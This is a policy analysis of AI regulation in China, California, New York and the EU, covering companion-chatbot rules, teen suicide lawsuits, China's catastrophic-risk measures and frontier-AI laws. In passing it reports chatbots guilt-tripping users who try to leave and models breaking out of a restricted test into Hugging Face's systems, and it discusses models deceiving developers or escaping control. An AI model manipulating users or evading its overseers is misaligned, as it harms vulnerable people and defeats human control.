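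| **Enforcement** | The CAC and other agencies | Injured users, through the courts | The attorney general |
| **Penalties** | Suspension of the service and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

According to *China Daily*, Setzer understood that he was talking to an AI and became dependent on it anyway. He would have learned nothing new from a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, which is the main protection New York gives people who are not in crisis. His case suggests that the Chinese ban on virtual partners for minors matters more, because it addresses what happened to him much more directly. The ban works only if the company finds out the user's age.

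China also requires companies to stop the service as soon as a user asks to leave. Xin cites a Harvard Business School study of companion apps in which chatbots responded to goodbyes with guilt-tripping or emotional pressure. According to Xin, neither American law has a comparable rule.

The Chinese rules also reduce users' privacy, because a company must analyze private conversations to notice "extreme emotions" or signs of dependence, and must keep network logs. The rules also repeat the political bans of the earlier rules. Companies give lonely users more protection in China than in New York, but users in China also have more reason to be careful about what they say.

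Both countries' rules may not cover people who become attached to a general-purpose assistant. Fortune (2025) reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从"功能漂移"到"成本倒逼"*, doubts that rules for one type of service can work when a general chatbot can cause the same dependence. Singer and Sheehan say the two American laws are also ambiguous on this point.

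China's requirements on extreme emotions and self-harm cover users of any age, but only minors and older people get additional protection. Other adults can be vulnerable too. In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of frequent conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) proposes special protection also for people whose mental condition makes them vulnerable.

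### Families, lobbyists and legislators in the United States

Other lawsuits followed Garcia's. *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens*, by Parvez, reports that the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta sued Character.AI in Colorado in September 2025, alleging that she had told a chatbot "almost daily" that she was thinking of harming herself. Some litigants had organized help. The Tech Justice Law Project is involved in a suit against Character.AI's parent company, and one of its lawyers told Research Money that until recently it had been hard to get legal remedies for this kind of harm.

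The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies that same month. Torney (2025), of the children's media organization Common Sense Media, told a Senate committee that children were using the chatbots "at massive scale" and that harm was already documented. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families.

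Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced California's law, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. His first version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, which can make an app addictive, and from encouraging them to use it more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. They also removed a requirement for independent audits, which the state chamber of commerce and two technology lobbies had opposed. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the changes had weakened the bill.

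Padilla's bill kept users' right to sue, although industry groups had opposed that too. Users who sue must show actual injury, such as self-harm or diagnosable psychological trauma. New York's legislators began with a broad right to sue, but after warnings about abusive lawsuits they allowed only the attorney general to sue. Any penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund.

Independent organizations were active on both sides in California, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped defeat the closest American equivalent of China's ban on inducing dependence. In China, where no such group could fight the ban in public, it stayed in the final rules. The US Constitution may also help explain the difference, since courts have treated computer code and platforms' choices about content as protected speech.

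China may have borrowed some of the rules that its draft shares with American law. SB 243 became law in October 2025, two months before the CAC's draft, and Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese policy experts follow American legislation closely and often adapt parts they find useful. But reminders to take a break also fit China's older rules on games, so the similarity alone is weak evidence of borrowing.

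Western safety advocates don't appear in the accounts of either Chinese measure. Sociologists, journalists and officials produced the protection for riders. Standards experts, legal scholars and the CAC worked on the chatbot rules. In the United States, the best-documented pressure came from parents, their lawyers and child-safety groups. Xin names the opponents of SB 243 but few of its supporters, so a group concerned with catastrophic risk could have backed the bill without appearing in her account.

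### Enforcement without independent organizations

The Chinese rules had a large effect before anyone paid a fine. Tencent withdrew user-made chatbot characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close similar features in Doubao and Qwen on the day the rules took effect. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the companies feared high compliance costs and could not tell where "emotional interaction" begins. They were probably also worried that their services could be suspended, but not much about the fines, since the largest possible fine equals two days of penalties in New York.

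It is harder to find out whether the remaining services obey because the conversations are private, which Xue considers a particular difficulty for regulators. Companies assess their own safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and provincial officials review the reports in writing once a year. In July an official at a state standards institute told Xinhua that the supervisory measures still needed more detail.

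Newspapers do some of the checking. According to 张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, the *Southern Metropolis Daily* began testing companion apps before and after the rules took effect, partly to see whether their minor modes protect children. The article also presented posters promoting the rules, which the newspaper had made with a regional AI safety laboratory and an industry association. A newspaper that helps promote the rules can more easily expose a company for breaking them than a regulator for ignoring the breach.

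Chinese users can go to court over some harms. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed by Legal Daily (2026), points out that when a company mishandles personal data, the law presumes it is at fault unless it proves otherwise. But the companion rules provide for administrative penalties and have no equivalent of SB 243's right to damages.

China's approach therefore lacks people who can keep up the pressure after the first outcry, collect evidence the companies don't supply and challenge the regulator if it loses interest. If a chatbot injures a child in California, the parent can sue under SB 243, and a group like the Tech Justice Law Project can help. A Chinese parent who thinks a company is encouraging dependence can complain to the company and then to the CAC. If neither acts, the parent may have to wait for the press to create public pressure, as the *Renwu* article did.

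## China's measures against catastrophic AI risk

Unlike China's rules on feeds, labels, chatbots and companions, its work on catastrophic risk involved Western safety advocates. Foreign scientists and campaigners met the Chinese experts behind this work at conferences in Beijing and summits in Europe, and some of the results closely follow foreign examples. Since 2024 the work has produced a party instruction, a set of company pledges, a national network of research institutes and three versions of an official framework, but almost none of it is binding on developers.

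### Chinese concern before 2023

Some influential Chinese scientists were writing about extreme risks before most of the foreign contact began. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, coauthored a paper on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The paper discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. Gao and his coauthors expected this to end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that researchers abroad had been debating such claims for years. The paper was notable because Gao had access to power. He sat on several government advisory bodies, and by 2024 he was the only scientist who had led the Politburo, the party's top policymaking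 body, in a study session on AI.

In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued six ethical norms for AI, including that developers should ensure AI is always under human control. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who is also prominent in debates over the CAC's rules, chaired the committee. The norms had little legal weight and came from a single ministry.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates the first worries among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. It also mentions a set of principles from 2019, developed under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, which included the idea that AI should be safe and controllable. Such phrases are ambiguous because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Party leaders had been calling for "safe, reliable and controllable"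 AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly had national security and sovereign control of the technology in mind.

This concern arose before the open letters and summits of 2023, but after some contact with foreigners. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu leads, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to CISS (2026). Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, but he had spent thirty years at American universities before returning in 2004. The "intelligence explosion" in Gao's paper is an idea that a British mathematician, I. J. Good, published in 1965. Chinese scientists took up the concern without a campaign to persuade them, but they borrowed much of its content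 from abroad.

The 2021 norms called for AI to remain under human control, and so did Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. Xi repeated the demand at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the party's theory journal printed it again that November. The phrase's appearance in an official Chinese document two years before the leadership adopted it, and before any of the joint statements with foreign scientists, is good evidence that the contact of 2023 did not introduce the idea to Chinese officials. It is weaker evidence of what they mean by it, since a government may insist on human control of AI mainly to protect its own control.

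### The contact that began in 2023

ChatGPT made catastrophic AI risk a respectable subject in China, as it did elsewhere, and contacts with Western safety advocates then multiplied quickly. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development in March 2023. In May, leading Chinese academics and businesspeople signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, held a full day of talks by Chinese and Western computer scientists on the safety of the most advanced AI systems.

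That October Yao and Xue coauthored a paper on extreme risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI. They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Shortly afterwards Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement proposing red lines that developers should not cross. The signers included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers.

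The British government invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which was controversial. China sent a vice minister of science who was a former AI researcher, and signed a declaration with 28 other parties acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration imposed no new requirements, but the Chinese delegates saw Britain and the United States announce the first government institutes for testing such models.

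Most of these contacts were brief. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that convenes safety discussions and publishes safety research, is the closest thing China has to a permanent safety advocate. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Kwan Yee Ng, a staff member, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led at the British government's request. Concordia does much of the same work as Western safety organizations in London and Washington, and it has close ties to them. Singer and colleagues do not say who funds it. That information would help show whether Concordia is an extension of the Western field, supported mostly by foreign money, or more of a substitute, supported mostly by Chinese money.

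None of these people ran a public campaign. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), warnings of doom feel remote and Western to many people in China, who trust the government to shut down a rogue system. The scientists didn't need public support the way the delivery riders did. Sheehan notes that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than their peers do in the United States, because they fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, whereas company executives tend to dominate the American debate. A foreign campaigner who convinced Yao or Xue therefore had a better route to Chinese officials than a petition.

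### What China has adopted since 2024

| Date | Measure | Source | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Call for a system to oversee AI safety | Party leadership | No, it instructs officials |
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | No, though regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| November 2024 | Agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons | Xi and US President Joe Biden | No, it concerns governments |
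| December 2024 | Company safety commitments | Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | No, they are voluntary |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Universities and research institutes, with government support | No |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia | No |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | The law does, but its article on AI sets tasks for the state |
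| November 2026 | Promise of safety standards for the whole life of an AI system | National Development and Reform Commission | Not yet |

The party's instruction came from the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Its official English translation calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan interpreted the clause by its position. It follows passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats, while a separate section covers generative AI's content, so the leadership seems to have had large threats to public safety in mind, not censorship. But an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and made no explicit reference to loss of control. A senior provincial official later came closer in the *People's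 Daily*, calling for research into controlling large general-purpose models.

TC260's framework is the most detailed official text. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), described how it has changed. The 2024 version focused on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. In 2025 the committee added wider effects, such as on employment and ethics, and basic principles for trustworthy AI. The 2026 version pays much more attention to robots and to agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

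Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance with a CAC technical center, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. One of the five governing principles is about preventing loss of control, and an appendix covers managing risks from agents. But the principles also make innovation in AI the "first task". Wen called the framework guidance, not mandatory law, but expected regulators to measure companies against it. It could matter in practice, since China's filing procedure for chatbots also had more force than it did on paper.

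China's legislature added AI safety to binding law when it amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or to withhold models that have them. On 3 November 2026, the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. These measures may eventually go further than the new article, but until the standards exist, the only compulsory tests are the content tests for chatbots.

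### How China got its counterpart to the safety institutes

CnAISDA has the best-documented history of these measures, because Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents. The earliest sign they found that China might create such a body came in June 2024. At that month's conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically to comments by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, about a possible Chinese safety institute. This is the clearest recorded case in China of a Western safety advocate joining the discussion that preceded a measure.

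The Third Plenum's call followed in July, and some people in the field took it as encouragement. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the Chinese institute, and some put up websites claiming the role. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". After months of rumors, Fu Ying presented the new body at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

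CnAISDA was a coalition of existing organizations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab and the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT. This spared the government from having to choose among competing institutions. CnAISDA had no separate budget, dedicated employees or Chinese-language website, whereas Britain's institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and over a hundred staff. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that CnAISDA would test models itself. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Its name also varied by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

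CnAISDA's founders nevertheless put more about catastrophic risk into their plans than diplomacy required. By early 2025 AI safety institutes were losing interest in the subject, and neither France nor India had mentioned loss of control when announcing theirs that January. The Chinese network could probably have left it out too and still been accepted by the other institutes. But in their launch document, the founders called for warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The scientists probably meant what they wrote, whatever the officials who backed them wanted.

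### What Chinese developers do

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which had drafted a pledge on online content for the CAC in 2019, published safety commitments by Chinese AI companies. Singer and colleagues count seventeen signers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, while some other accounts give sixteen. The text closely resembles the commitments that developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit that May. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments at the time, and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed them around the time of the Paris summit.

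A second round of the Chinese commitments, issued under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, included slightly more on preventing extreme risks. DeepSeek was not part of it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same researchers as the Carnegie paper, reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was also patchy elsewhere.

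State-backed researchers have done more than the companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a framework for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced models, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had largely neglected, such as deception by models and help with biological or chemical weapons. No model crossed the researchers' red lines, but several reached an intermediate zone that warranted more caution. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American developer Anthropic, saw the work as a sign that Chinese and Western evaluations were converging. The lab had used Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

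The laboratory behind these tests doesn't decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model. Sheehan noticed the same division in 2024, when Chinese universities were publishing a growing amount of technical safety research and the leading companies were publishing very little. Outside evaluators can find a danger, but a company has to act on it, and no Chinese rule specifies what test result should stop a release.

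The Future of Life Institute's safety index allows a rough comparison. In its December 2025 edition, the three Chinese developers received grades of D or D-minus, while the three highest-ranked companies, all American, got between C and C-plus. Meta and xAI, also American, got a D, so nationality doesn't fully explain the grades. The index is a fair measure of what outsiders can check, but it relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests in private and publishes nothing will score badly.

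Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so testing before release is more important. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, so its maker can't withdraw it later or watch for misuse. Fu has defended this openness against Bengio's warnings. She accepts that open models may be easier to misuse, but argues that openness lets more people find their faults.

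Meanwhile, some companies are working towards the kind of AI that TC260's drafters worry about. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI a very plain idea. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond that level. That would explain why they can sign a safety pledge and pursue self-improvement without seeing much of a contradiction.

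### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Gao had used the concept of an intelligence explosion five years earlier. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

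The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, autonomous weapons, the gap between rich and poor countries, and unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. To keep AI under human control, the essay proposes measures including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But it recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate alerts and disaster relief, and it doesn't propose slowing development or making companies test their models. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The editors evidently stood by the passage, because they repeated it on the journal's website eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

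An earlier article on the same website shows that some of the ideas came from the West. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a restricted test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) used the incident to explain loss of control to Chinese readers. Zhong cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control entirely, and Elon Musk's warnings. For the skeptical view, Zhong cited Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. The article cited no Chinese scientist on either side, but it drew a Chinese lesson from the incident, that the United States had left AI to the market and paid too little attention to safety.

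Hinton had given his estimate in Shanghai, at the 2025 World AI Conference. His visit probably made him easier to quote. But the paperclip idea reached the party's website through books and articles, and the most persuasive material was an accident at an American company.

### Foreign scientists, diplomacy or better Chinese models

Contact with foreign scientists clearly shaped some of China's measures against catastrophic AI risk. CnAISDA presented itself as the counterpart of the British and American institutes. Without the Seoul summit, the company commitments would have been worded differently, even if the industry alliance had produced some other safety text. Shanghai AI Lab used software from London and worked on its framework with a partner that had Oxford connections. But in each case governments and companies supplied much of the example China followed, so Western advocates can claim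 only part of the credit.

There is less evidence of foreign contact behind the measures that carry more state authority. Nobody has traced the Third Plenum's clause or the Cybersecurity Law amendment to a conversation with foreigners. Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership, and cite an April 2025 Politburo study session that called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. That language resembles the thresholds in CnAISDA's launch document, but it also resembles what the Third Plenum had said about biological threats and disasters, so officials may have been applying their usual emergency procedures to a new hazard.

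China's wish to take part in international talks explains CnAISDA's design better than any fear of AI does. A body that deals with foreign counterparts but does no testing is useful to a government worried about being excluded from those talks. Sheehan reports that Chinese officials had repeatedly expressed that worry, and Singer and colleagues think it was probably the main reason the government supported CnAISDA. China's ambitions have since grown. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic push at the United Nations, and China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

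Diplomacy also helps to explain why China's positions on AI risk can seem inconsistent. At their September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents. That same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow development as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). The Chinese government was willing to discuss the danger but suspicious of a remedy that might preserve an American lead. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (MIRI, 2026) collects many statements by Chinese leaders, including Xi's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, chose the statements to show willingness. Most come from speeches to foreign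 or mixed audiences, where a government seeking influence would say such things whether or not it was worried.

But China's wish for a seat in international talks is a poor explanation for documents written mainly for people at home. Foreign governments would hardly have noticed if the Third Plenum had left AI out of its list of public dangers, or if TC260 had not warned Chinese companies about self-improving systems. The *Qiushi* essay is harder to classify, because party officials read the journal but the essay was about China's role in the world.

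Perhaps Chinese leaders worry more now because a dangerous model could be Chinese. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison in July 2026, and that a Chinese model beat leading American ones in a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Singer and colleagues had predicted in 2025 that Chinese leaders would worry more about dangers arising inside the country than about those of foreign products that most citizens can't use.

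China's success in building competitive models can't be the origin of the policy, because the ethical norms, the Bletchley summit, the Third Plenum and the company commitments all came before January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model convinced many observers that China could compete. Better models may explain why the warnings have become more explicit since then, but they haven't yet led to stricter duties. The immediate effect of DeepSeek's success was a push to spread AI through the economy faster. DeepSeek signed the safety commitments a month before R1's release and did not join the next round.

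Each explanation therefore accounts for a different part of what happened. The concern began with Chinese scientists, who drew on foreign ideas. Foreign contact gave them models to copy and prestigious allies, and the government's diplomatic interests gave them an official platform. If Western advocates had not engaged with China, it would probably still have had Gao's paper, the norms and some general language about human control. The difference so far is in voluntary measures, since China would probably not have had CnAISDA in its present form or company pledges and tests so close to the Western ones.

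*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that China's leaders really believe in climate change, because they are moving away from coal, which the country has in abundance. If they cared only about energy security, they would have kept burning it. Comparable evidence that they take catastrophic AI risk seriously would be a measure that sets back China's other interests and wins it no diplomatic credit. For example, China could make Moonshot AI or DeepSeek delay a model that fails a test for weapons knowledge, but it has no such rule yet.

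Chan also thinks that Chinese policymakers must see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. If so, a Western organization may do more good by helping people like Zeng than by lobbying the Chinese government. In February 2026 Zeng told a *People's Daily* commentator that it was better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible disaster. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English. Seven months later China's foreign ministry rejected much the same proposal from the head of an American company.

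## Frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Chinese developers have so far only promised to manage catastrophic risks, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the subject. These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Safety advocates, frontier developers and willing legislators all took part in making the laws, so it is harder than in the Chinese cases to tell whether the measures would have appeared without the advocates.

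### SB 1047, the bill that failed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quotes a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons", where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The blog credits the bill's three sponsors with much of its detail.

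In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that proposes the bill or campaigns for it alongside the legislator who carries it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as sponsors. The fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Encode Justice is a youth-led group concerned with many harms from AI. Economic Security California Action campaigns about economic power, and its director spoke mainly about holding large technology companies accountable in a State Senate press release.

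According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a common measure of how much computing goes into a model. Before training one, a developer would have had to write safety protocols, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have required outside audits. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offenses.

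Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren opposed the bill (Government Technology, *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*). The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also lists the state chamber of commerce and several independent researchers as opponents. Wiener amended the bill in August, partly on advice from Anthropic, and dropped a planned oversight body (THE Journal, *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Anthropic then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Elon Musk unexpectedly backed the bill (Fortune, 2024). The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024).

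Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection looked stronger three months later, when DeepSeek released its V3 model. The usual estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

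In the case of SB 1047, safety advocates were present but the safeguard was not enacted. The advocates had a capable legislator, large majorities and cautious support from one frontier developer, yet one official, Governor Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which left room for another bill.

### SB 53 and what Wiener gave up

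After the veto, Newsom asked a working group for recommendations. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticized SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their final report of June 2025 emphasized transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged Wiener to go ahead with a new bill.

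In July he expanded SB 53, a smaller bill already under way. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, said the amendments would turn the group's recommendations into law. Encode sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an American group that works on laws against catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law has four main duties:

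1. **Safety framework.** Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a document explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased models and decide on a release. They must follow it and review it every year.
2. **Transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model. The large ones must add a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
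3. **Incident reports.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
4. **Whistleblowers.** Companies may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

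The law leaves the content of the framework to the company, and it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so probably only the deception clause could have made the break-in reportable.

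Much of this narrowness dates from September 2025, when Wiener made amendments to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's analysis lists them:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent audits** | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| **Revenue of a large developer** | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
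| **Risk assessments of models used only inside the company** | Public | Confidential summary for the state |

Even then, the state chamber of commerce, the trade group TechNet and a computer industry association opposed the bill unless Wiener changed it further. They argued that it should cover risky models whatever the developer's size, and cited DeepSeek. The bill's many supporters included Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute and the safety laboratory Redwood Research, but also trade unions, parents' groups and Common Sense Media. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. It took effect in January 2026.

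### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly with a master's degree in machine learning, began work on a similar bill before SB 53 took shape. His early draft included safety plans, whistleblower protection and third-party audits but left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its new state board. He had studied the objections to SB 1047 and thought some were made in good faith.

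Bores told Transformer he wanted a law because he thought the leading American developers had failed to live up to the spirit of the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Some had released models without publishing safety information. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* also reports that he gave the top AI companies affected by the bill two drafts before introducing it. Some offered substantial comments, while others, including Californian venture capital firms, gave none and later spent money trying to defeat the bill.

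The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same sums for a model whose training computation cost $100 million, which suggests that parts of the Californian bill carried over into New York's after Newsom vetoed it.

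New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has voted, so most of the visible lobbying came after the vote. State disclosures show that the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July, a month after the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Its registered lobbying therefore cannot have shaped what the legislature passed.

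Opponents also went after Bores himself. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which supported the bill, says he was the first politician named as a target by Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the text of SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the legislators won back a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, more detailed safety plans and a new state office for AI. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a rule based on the cost of computing, which would have covered start-ups with large investments and little revenue, as well as Chinese developers with lower revenues.

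Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) think SB 53 probably seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Both explanations may be true. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result.

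Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the final text has no whistleblower clause. However, the new office may add reporting duties by regulation, without another vote.
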